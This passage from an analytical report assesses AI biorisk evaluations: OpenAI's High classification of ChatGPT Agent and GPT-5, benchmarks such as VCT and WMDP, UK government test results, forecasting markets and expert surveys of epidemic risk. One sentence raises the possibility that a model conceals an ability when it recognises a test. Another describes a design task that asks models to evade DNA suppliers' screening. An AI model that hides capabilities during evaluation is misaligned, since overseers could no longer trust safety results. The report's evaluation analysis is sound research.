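The trial is also weak evidence about small effects. OpenAI designed it to detect a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 to 16 percentage points based on the published margins. The data are evidence against an effect that large. But treating the groups as independent gives a 95% interval for the first topic from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, so moderate help remains possible.

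OpenAI nevertheless used the trial, in which it said "novices were unable to gain significant uplift", to support the broader claim that the risk from users who collect dangerous information bit by bit is low. Yet its own threat analysis assumes that an attacker would keep probing the model for weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz is a poor test of that. OpenAI repeated the claim for GPT-5 and cited the same trial, although the participants had used ChatGPT Agent.

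The evidence was more reassuring for Critical, the next threshold up. Experts from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether ChatGPT Agent could help design new threats when run without its safeguards. They found that it summarised published work well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

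### What GPT-5 added

For GPT-5's reasoning version, OpenAI reused most of its earlier tests, along with its analysis of how attackers might proceed and its test results for the automated monitors. It also moved the virology troubleshooting questions to a harder format in which several answers can be right. All the models still beat the experts, but the change means the July and August scores cannot be compared directly.

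The main new test was TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps of any they had taken from a publication. They wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure. Because the procedures are not online and the answers are open-ended, the test avoids the main weaknesses of both ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge questions. GPT-5 scored highest of all the models, but it beat o3 by one percentage point, or between one and two of the 156 questions.

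SecureBio's second assessment was much more systematic than its first, with ten runs of each evaluation. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3. The human experts in the table answered only questions chosen to match their expertise.

| SecureBio benchmark | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
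| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | None given |

On the human pathogen test, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version, and the helpful-only version of o3 scored 12 points lower than its ordinary version. Refusals were rare on these benchmarks, so removing them could raise scores only slightly, and the extra training may have reduced the models' abilities. The two versions of GPT-5 were also dated two weeks apart, which could explain part of its gap. Still, results from helpful-only models may be somewhat too low, which is a reason to take OpenAI's "lower bound" seriously.

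GPT-5 also performed about as well as o3 on longer tasks. It scored slightly lower than o3 on the DNA design exercise and somewhat higher on a version that also required the design to evade suppliers' screening. At writing instructions for a laboratory robot, it scored 0.15, against 0.22 for both o3 and experienced humans. On a long virology design task, it scored 0.825, compared with 0.830 for o3. OpenAI gave no threshold for that task. Anthropic had set a rule-in threshold of 0.8 for Opus 4 on a similar task, but the two tests may differ in content and scoring.

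These results would not have supported OpenAI's July argument, because they show hardly any gain over o3 to add to the total. OpenAI instead cited readiness for later updates, a reason that was more candid and fits the evidence better. Because the August classification was made for that reason, it is very weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous than earlier models.

Readers had to rely on OpenAI for SecureBio's findings because both assessments appeared as summaries in OpenAI's system cards. SecureBio has since published its own accounts of its work on later models, such as the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

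### No published line

Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A score above one is not conclusive, because OpenAI says that the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are.

In the biology results for the two models, OpenAI calls only one number a threshold: 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile score among 12 experts. OpenAI does not explain why a novice would become dangerous with help from a model at that level. It reports the other human scores for comparison and attaches no consequence to a model passing them.

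The baselines alone don't determine where the High threshold lies. GPT-4o would have been rated High if beating the average virologist were enough. If a model had to match the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test, neither ChatGPT Agent nor GPT-5 would have qualified. OpenAI could have set the threshold anywhere between these two standards, and nobody outside the company can tell which results would have kept ChatGPT Agent below it.

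The classification was still plausible. The models matched or beat individual specialists on several kinds of question, and none of the tests showed that a persistent novice would fail. But OpenAI did not connect the scores to the risk by estimating, for example, how much more likely a novice would be to succeed with a model that scores 45% on a benchmark than with one that scores 35%. Without such an estimate, "on the cusp" describes the company's impression. OpenAI's later accounts offer no firmer finding. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, for example, still calls ChatGPT Agent the first model that the company "treated as" High.

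The judgement still had a large effect on how OpenAI justified the release. In April, OpenAI had written that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. Once it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, it could no longer rely on that reason for biology. It had to claim that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, so the safety of the release depended on how well they worked. Outside testers found weaknesses in the safeguards before both releases, and OpenAI said it had fixed some and was working on others.

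### Praise, worry and the search-engine objection

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed the decision because OpenAI had not waited for proof. Nikki Teran is a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran called a High classification without definitive evidence the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. Teran also praised the system card's detail and the amount of outside testing.

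Teran endorsed the policy but did not examine whether the test scores indicated that a threshold had been crossed. Teran also qualified the praise, writing that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months and asking how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users. Teran was also unsure how OpenAI would vet the researchers it planned to give less restricted access.

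The day after the release, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that the model seemed to pose more risk than its predecessors on some tests and performed much like o3 on others. That is a fair summary, but both of its examples of greater risk, the ten World-Class Biology questions and the task on obtaining a pathogen, came from SecureBio's small hand-run assessment. Transformer credited OpenAI for acting, but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies. That complaint is stronger because OpenAI had not published a cut-off score, so the opposite judgement from the same results would have been just as hard to prove wrong.

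OpenAI's staff were more worried about readers who thought the risk was imaginary. In a post quoted by Nolan, Boaz Barak rejected the common objection that a language model only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. He wrote that this may have been true in 2024 but "is definitely not true today". He added that ChatGPT Agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice closer to that of a subject expert.

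The tests partly support Barak. The tacit knowledge questions and those in TroubleshootingBench depend on experience and unpublished procedures, so a search engine would not easily answer them. Models did well on the tacit knowledge questions, and the seven experts' ratings fit the comparison with a specialist. But ChatGPT Agent's clearest advantage over o3 was better search. It found obscure papers and combined them, and the experts thought it might reduce days of research to minutes.

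Better searching can still be uplift if it helps someone find or understand a paper that they would not have found or understood with a search engine alone. How much this matters under OpenAI's threshold depends on what would otherwise have stopped that person. Saving several days of reading makes little difference to a months-long project that fails in the laboratory, but it could matter a great deal to someone who would have given up during the reading.

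## Independent benchmarks of biological knowledge

Outside researchers could compare models on benchmarks with a published design, but they could not repeat most of the companies' tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so researchers can give the same one to Claude, ChatGPT and their rivals. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations and 50% of OpenAI's. The public benchmarks that companies used most often were VCT, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

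### How virologists wrote VCT

SecureBio designed VCT to measure the kind of help a researcher gets from experienced colleagues when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and harm, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

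For a human baseline, virologists with internet access answered questions in their self-declared specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark in April 2025. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

The scoring lowers the experts' average considerably. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, and someone who was right about 85% would score 44%. On those assumptions, o3 is clearly ahead of the experts, but by less than its doubled score suggests.

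The answer key is also a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio thinks individual experts often miss the consensus, while models reproduce it because they have learned from the scattered writings of the whole field. A model that beats 94% of virologists therefore agrees with the profession's usual advice more often than they do. That is still worrying, because novices lack this advice. But SecureBio also noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to wonder how to grade models on subjects where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

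Critics often object that only someone who already knows a lot could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly agrees, but says that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. That is plausible, but VCT does not test it, because a virologist has already chosen the details that matter and put them in the question. A novice might not notice those details. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai also called VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only a single question and answer, with no conversation.

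### LAB-Bench and WMDP

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether models could be useful research assistants. Its questions cover searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, working with DNA sequences and correcting faulty protocols. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier and that some of its tasks were unrealistic, such as reading a figure without the rest of the paper.

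OpenAI adapted its ProtocolQA test from the part of LAB-Bench with the same name. Ho and Berg doubt that the errors added to its protocols resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Multiple choice also seems to make the task much easier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives a human baseline of 79% for the original multiple-choice format, while the median expert scored 42% on OpenAI's open-ended version, although different people took the two tests.

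WMDP is further from laboratory work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 questions with four options each, 1,273 of them on biology. One of the researchers' main aims was to support work on "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, they wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of the dangerous material, and filtered out anything sensitive. A model with a high score knows facts close to the dangerous ones, but may not know the dangerous ones themselves.

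Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT tests tacit knowledge that would matter for producing viruses, and its answers are hard to find online. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and many WMDP questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. These are reasons to think that VCT measures something closer to the relevant skill, but they do not show that a model with a given VCT score makes a novice more likely to succeed.

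### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate better models from worse ones. Ho and Berg plotted scores on public biology benchmarks over time and found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023. By mid-2025 they clearly outscored the experts on most benchmarks and were approaching perfect scores. On the biology part of WMDP, for example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 87.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 87.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 86.3% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, against an expert baseline of 60.5%.

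VCT was the exception. Anthropic had called it saturated in the Opus 4 system card because models had passed the expert average, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was below 44%, so VCT would have been saturated only if more than half of its questions were faulty, which they found implausible given how carefully the questions had been reviewed. VCT could therefore still be used to measure improvements in models, though no longer to show that they knew less than experts.

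Models have since scored higher on VCT. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, beating every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. The best of 13 models that anyone can download also outscored experts, with 56.4% against 21.1% on the text-only questions of a revised VCT, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5's test included questions with images.

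Benchmark makers have responded with harder tests. Laurent and colleagues replaced most of the multiple-choice questions with open ones and set more realistic tasks, and models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original benchmark. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated statistically how difficult each task is and how well it distinguishes between models. They found that many tasks had become uninformative, but a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter more for real-world risk, so an average score on an old benchmark can hide these gains.

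### Why low scores say more than high ones

When Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark, they noted that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but that one with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

Failing to beat experts on a benchmark can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe than beating them is that it is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten can give a novice dangerous help, that 95% of those models beat the experts, and that half of the harmless models do too. A model that fails to beat the experts then has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. For a model that does beat them, the chance rises from 10% to about 17%. As models improve, more of the harmless ones beat the experts, and once they all do, beating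 the experts leaves the chance at about 10%.

Ho and Berg reached the same view, calling good results "highly ambiguous". They made a partial exception for VCT, where they thought beating experts lent special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions.

Low scores are reassuring only if the testers have brought out the model's full ability, and a model might conceal an ability if it recognises a test. Refusals can also lower a score. In SecureBio's April 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would have understated the model's knowledge.

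### Models passed the experts before the companies acted

Several models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released without the stronger classification were already above the human baselines.

| Model | Release | Benchmark result | Company's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | Better than 75% of virologists on VCT | Below CBRN-3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 87.1% on WMDP biology, experts 60.5% | Below CBRN-3 |
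| o3 | April 2025 | Better than 94% of virologists on VCT | Below High |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.7% on WMDP biology, experts 60.5% | Below High |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, fifteen months before Opus 4, was the first model to beat the median virologist on VCT. If beating experts on such questions had been enough to trigger stronger protections, both companies should have introduced them well before the summer of 2025.

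SecureBio did not publish the VCT results until April 2025, so nobody could have cited them when Gemini 1.5 Pro came out. SecureBio itself was surprised to find that models had passed the experts a year earlier. But the delay does not explain OpenAI's choices. The published results put o3 far ahead of most specialists, yet OpenAI kept o3 below High and first used that classification for ChatGPT Agent, which did no better than o3 on OpenAI's virology questions.

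Benchmarks therefore cannot explain why the warnings came with Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic's newer evidence came from its planning trial and expert red-teaming, while OpenAI judged that small gains had added up. People who think expert-level troubleshooting advice is dangerous in itself can argue from the earlier scores that the companies acted more than a year late, and those who think hands-on work is the real obstacle can argue that the scores never justified a warning.

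The VCT paper was closer to the first position. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the paper recommended keeping the virology skills most open to misuse out of publicly available systems and using identity checks to control who could access them. This argument for restricting models already on the market did not depend on proof that any of them had crossed a company's threshold.

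### Tests by the UK government

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. Its results are a useful check on VCT because it wrote its own questions, kept them private and asked for open-ended answers. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with experts on several kinds of task but mostly does not name the models.

| Task | Expert score | When models first beat the experts |
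|---|---|---|
| More than 280 questions on biology | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments, in text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

By late 2025, the best models scored roughly 61% on the biology questions, compared with 38% for people with doctorates. Every leading model the institute tested beat the experts at troubleshooting in text. These results make it unlikely that models beat virologists on VCT only because they could choose from a list of statements.

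These results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on which none of the company's models had matched the median expert by August 2025. The two tests use different questions, and the institute uses language models as graders. It says that checking the graders' accuracy is a significant focus of its work. Neither test is therefore enough to conclude that models are better than experts at troubleshooting in general.

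Troubleshooting from images is the one result whose timing roughly matches the companies' decisions. The institute based these questions on problems a novice would meet when following a protocol, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading. Until shortly before mid-2025, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. Better advice could matter a great deal to someone working alone. But the institute does not say which model improved on these questions, and neither company gave the improvement as a reason for its decision. Most VCT questions also include images, and models beat experts on VCT much earlier, so the date of improvement depends heavily on the kind of question.

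The institute also tested models on longer tasks. In late 2024, models first wrote laboratory protocols that its graders judged feasible, and the institute confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Models had become good at individual steps but still struggled to combine them. For example, they struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, even when they could find the sequences it required.

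### SecureBio's defence of benchmarks

SecureBio accepts much of the criticism but objects to dismissing benchmarks altogether. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests run on a computer, trials that measure what people achieve in a laboratory with a model's help, and real attacks or near misses. Even after an attack or near miss, investigators might struggle to prove that AI had made the difference.

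The case for the second tier is mostly practical. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model. A large enough laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might repeat it once a year, while companies release models every few months. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies of a drug, which help researchers decide what to test in patients but cannot replace a clinical trial. It also argues that waiting for better evidence is risky, because missing a real danger could be catastrophic, and that critics rarely take this risk into account.

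SecureBio has an interest in this argument, since it develops benchmarks and has tested models for both companies. But it acknowledges that answers can leak into a model's training data, and that a developer whose obligations depend on a score has a reason to keep the score low. It also says that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood", and that usefulness may jump suddenly at a level nobody can predict.

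It proposes using occasional trials to calibrate the cheaper tests. Researchers would record where a model helped or misled people in the laboratory, then check whether scores on benchmark questions about the same steps predicted those results. If they did, researchers could estimate a new model's uplift from its scores without running another trial. Neither company published such a calibration in 2025.

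## Forecasts that a company would announce a crossing

Before the summer of 2025, several groups of forecasters estimated how likely OpenAI or Anthropic was to announce that a model had crossed the company's threshold. Neither company then said clearly whether a model had crossed, so the people running the forecasts had to decide whether a precautionary classification counted, and they disagreed.

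### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed people on how AI would progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that scored High or above for CBRN risk "pre-mitigation", meaning before OpenAI added safeguards.

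The organisers recruited mainly through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter. In a retrospective written with them, Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People this worried had little reason to play down the danger, yet most thought a High rating unlikely. Some had strong forecasting credentials, but the background questions were about AI, so it is unclear how many knew much biology.

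The survey covered all four risk categories in OpenAI's framework at the time.

| Risk category | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Not scored, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

The starting levels here are Epoch's. Binksmith and colleagues list CBRN as Low and cybersecurity as Medium, apparently having swapped the two.

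OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's strong results made some later forecasts more aggressive. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The 30% figure therefore combines the views of people who had seen different evidence.

### Why respondents thought High was unlikely

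Under OpenAI's original framework, a model could reach High for CBRN either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by helping people with basic training enough that they could create a CBRN threat. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop anything truly new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. These respondents also did not expect models to meaningfully help non-experts.

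Epoch suspects that some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. Respondents had made a similar argument about a cybersecurity benchmark, that a high score would bring a company unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch gives this explanation little weight for CBRN, because OpenAI would have had the same incentive in every category.

That reply overlooks the extra requirement attached to a High rating. If a model scored High before mitigation, Binksmith and colleagues explain, OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards that reduced the risk before releasing it. The company therefore had more reason to avoid a High rating than a Medium one. The forecasts fit this explanation, since respondents gave both moves to High lower odds than either move to Medium. They may also simply have thought that High was much harder to reach.

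Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ran the same question under the title *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Six forecasters gave a combined 27% in January 2025, and nine gave 40% in a later snapshot. At another, undated point, the combined forecast was 10%. With so few forecasters, one or two people can change the result a lot, so the January figure adds little support to the survey's 30%.

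After GPT-5's release, the blog post *AI and Biological Risk* cited a 65% forecast from an unnamed platform for a question with the same wording. By then OpenAI had treated two models as High. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, but much of the remaining doubt was probably about whether a precautionary classification would count as a crossing.

### The Manifold markets on ASL-3

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions about the future, and the market price serves as a probability. The person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves. At least three markets depended on whether a model would reach ASL-3, and their creators did not all treat Opus 4 the same way.

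Zvi Mowshowitz's Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* stood at 81% with 53 traders before Opus 4 came out. Mowshowitz had promised to resolve it using personal judgement and to give Anthropic's statements a lot of weight. It resolved Yes on 23 May, the day after the release. One trader objected that the question was about a model's capabilities, and that Anthropic had said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Someone replied that if Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 precautions, the model was ASL-3.

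The disagreement arose partly because the meaning of ASL-3 had changed. The market used the definition from Anthropic's original policy, in which ASL-3 described a type of AI system, and the objection was sound under that definition. By 2025, ASL-3 referred to a set of protections, which Anthropic could apply as a precaution. Mowshowitz's own commentary on Claude 4 also shows that the resolution reveals little about capability, because he predicted that Anthropic would probably find that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

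Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had a stricter rule, which required Anthropic or its leaders to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". The market stood at 72% with 27 traders before Opus 4 was released. After the release, its creator planned to resolve it as Yes, until a trader pointed out that Anthropic had only failed to rule the threshold out. The creator then decided to wait for a final determination, since the announcement was plainly hedged. Manifold still showed 89% at one point after that decision. By the time of *AI and Biological Risk*, the forecast for a question with the same wording had fallen to 37%, probably because months had passed without a clearer statement from Anthropic.

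In another Manifold market, people bet on which kind of capability would first qualify an Anthropic model for ASL-3. The market's creator called Opus 4 "a bit dicey" and decided it did not count yet. On 24 November 2025, the creator planned to resolve the market based on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which seemed to qualify much more clearly on CBRN. The supporting sentence in Anthropic's system card was "we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". That sentence, too, is about safeguards and does not state that the model had the capability.

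All of these prices mix expectations about biology with expectations about autonomy. Under the original definition, a system could also be ASL-3 if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities", which have nothing to do with weapons. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a system works well enough alone that reasonable people would want to give it real tasks with real stakes. One trader in the stricter market thought models would probably meet the autonomy condition by 2025. Someone could therefore have bet heavily on Yes while expecting no biological uplift.

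### How the OpenAI question resolved

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve their CBRN question as ambiguous. OpenAI had replaced its framework the month before, and the new version tracked biological and chemical capability but had no CBRN category. The organisers eventually resolved the question as Yes.

The change of framework is a weak objection to that answer. OpenAI kept help for novices as the definition of High and moved help for experts developing new threats up to Critical. A model that met the new definition of High would therefore more or less have met the old one too.

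The question is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's precautionary wording. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a model as having a High score, but OpenAI only "treated" ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High. Yes is still a reasonable answer, because the question was about OpenAI's reporting, and a company that applies its High safeguards to a model has, for practical purposes, rated it High. But that answer doesn't show whether the model had the capability.

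Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made that decision. Lifland had led the writing of the questions, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*. As the person in charge of resolutions, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Nothing suggests that the decision was unfair, but an equally careful person could have kept to the answer the organisers had expected in May. The respondents' 30% forecast would then have gone unscored, so nobody could have called it too low.

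In its retrospective, Epoch AI attributed the low forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help with biology. It wrote that their doubts about help for non-experts "turned out wrong" because GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar". It gave no trial result or other measurement of uplift to support this.

Without such a measurement, the Yes result supports only the conclusion that OpenAI was more willing to use the High label than most respondents expected. OpenAI first used the label without having shown that the model met the definition. The respondents may also have been wrong about uplift, but showing that would require evidence about what novices can do with a model.

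### What a 30% forecast can show

A forecast of an announcement combines a belief about models with a belief about the company. In symbols:

P(High rating) = P(capable) × P(High rating if capable) + P(not capable) × P(High rating if not capable)

Two forecasters can give the same chance of a High rating from OpenAI while holding very different beliefs. Suppose one expects rapid progress and a company reluctant to give the rating. This forecaster sees a 40% chance that a model will reach the threshold, a 70% chance that OpenAI will rate it High if it does, and a 3% chance of a High rating if it doesn't. The other expects slow progress and a cautious company, and puts these chances at 10%, 80% and 24%, respectively. Both sets of estimates imply about a 30% chance of a High rating.

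If both forecasters learn only that OpenAI gave a High rating, the one who expected a reluctant company should be about 94% sure that a model reached the threshold, while the one who expected a cautious company should be only about 27% sure. Epoch's reading fits the first forecaster's beliefs, but OpenAI's stated reasons are closer to the second's, because the company described its decision as a precaution.

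Forecasters can avoid this problem by tying their predictions to something other than a company's label. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, participants estimated how the risk of an epidemic would change if models achieved specified test results. *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that models would be able to support novices by late 2025 and listed the odds of company announcements separately.

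Even as a forecast of OpenAI's behaviour, 30% was not clearly a mistake. If the right figure had been 60%, a Yes would have been twice as likely, so this result favours 60% over 30% by only two to one. The 30% is also a median, which doesn't show the spread of opinion, and at least half of those who answered gave 30% or more.

If the survey's medians for OpenAI's CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings had been exactly right and the outcomes independent, all three questions would have resolved as Yes about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that respondents expected too few increases in OpenAI's ratings. The company made all three decisions during the same run of model releases, so whatever led it to raise one rating could have led it to raise the others.

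## Expert surveys and outside models of the added risk

Two projects published in 2025 estimated the harm itself rather than forecasting company announcements, which could reflect either a dangerous model or a cautious company. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much particular AI abilities would raise the risk of a deadly epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research group GovAI, divided one route to an epidemic into steps and assigned a number to each.

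### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates. They were not a random sample of biologists, and people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do.

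Participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached a particular level of ability in the first quarter of 2026. The survey covered thirteen such assumptions. The table gives the experts' median answers for the main assumptions, plus two calculated columns.

| Assumption | Annual risk | Multiple of baseline | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
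|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on VCT | 1.5% | 5 | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 | 1,250 |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 | 400 |

On these figures, AI that matches the virologists adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. Widespread ability to make influenza adds 950, and the safeguards prevent 850 of those. These are minimums, because the smallest epidemic counted kills 100,000 people. If the average epidemic killed a million, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher.

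The 0.4% figure assumes that developers keep the weights of leading models private and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Anthropic and OpenAI could provide only some of these protections, so the figure does not measure how much their own measures reduced the risk.

### Why conditional forecasts of rare events are fragile

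Experience can hardly ever show whether such forecasts are right. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, with a likelihood ratio of 1.13 to 1.

Medians also hide disagreement. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compared biorisk experts with superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. The two groups gave nearly the same median chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, 0.85% and 1%, but their estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction differed about a hundredfold.

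The 2025 survey has a smaller gap of the same kind. Under the VCT assumption, the experts' median rose fivefold, while the superforecasters' less than doubled, from 0.38% to 0.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute described the two groups' results as similar. That description is more accurate for a more demanding assumption, in which AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza, writes plausible attack plans and helps people obtain the necessary DNA. The medians then rose to 2.3% for experts and 3% for superforecasters, nearly eight times the baseline in both groups.

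The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on the VCT, a written test, but at 1.25% if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which seems a much more direct danger. The difference may just be noise. Or the experts may have taken a high VCT score as a sign of rapid progress in general, including more help for skilled people. If so, only part of the 1.5% comes from troubleshooting advice, and the rest comes from other effects they expected to accompany such a score.

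### Whether the 1.5% figure applied after o3

TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, before SecureBio had published any VCT results. The median participant expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute then compared models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

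TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Whether that follows depends on what a forecaster should do when an unlikely condition turns out to be true. For a single consistent forecaster, the baseline is an average of two cases:

0.3% = P(condition met) × 1.5% + P(condition not met) × (risk if not met)

This forecaster could give the condition at most a 20% chance of being met, even if the risk without it were zero. A group's medians need not fit this limit exactly. If the forecaster learned that a model had met the condition, and learned nothing else, they should raise their risk estimate to 1.5%.

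People also learned what kind of model had met the condition. Anyone who thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until the 2030s probably pictured a very capable system when answering the question. If o3 reached the same score while being much weaker in other ways, its score is less alarming than the one they had imagined. But being wrong by five years or more about one ability is a reason to suspect that AI is ahead of expectations in others, which would raise the estimate.

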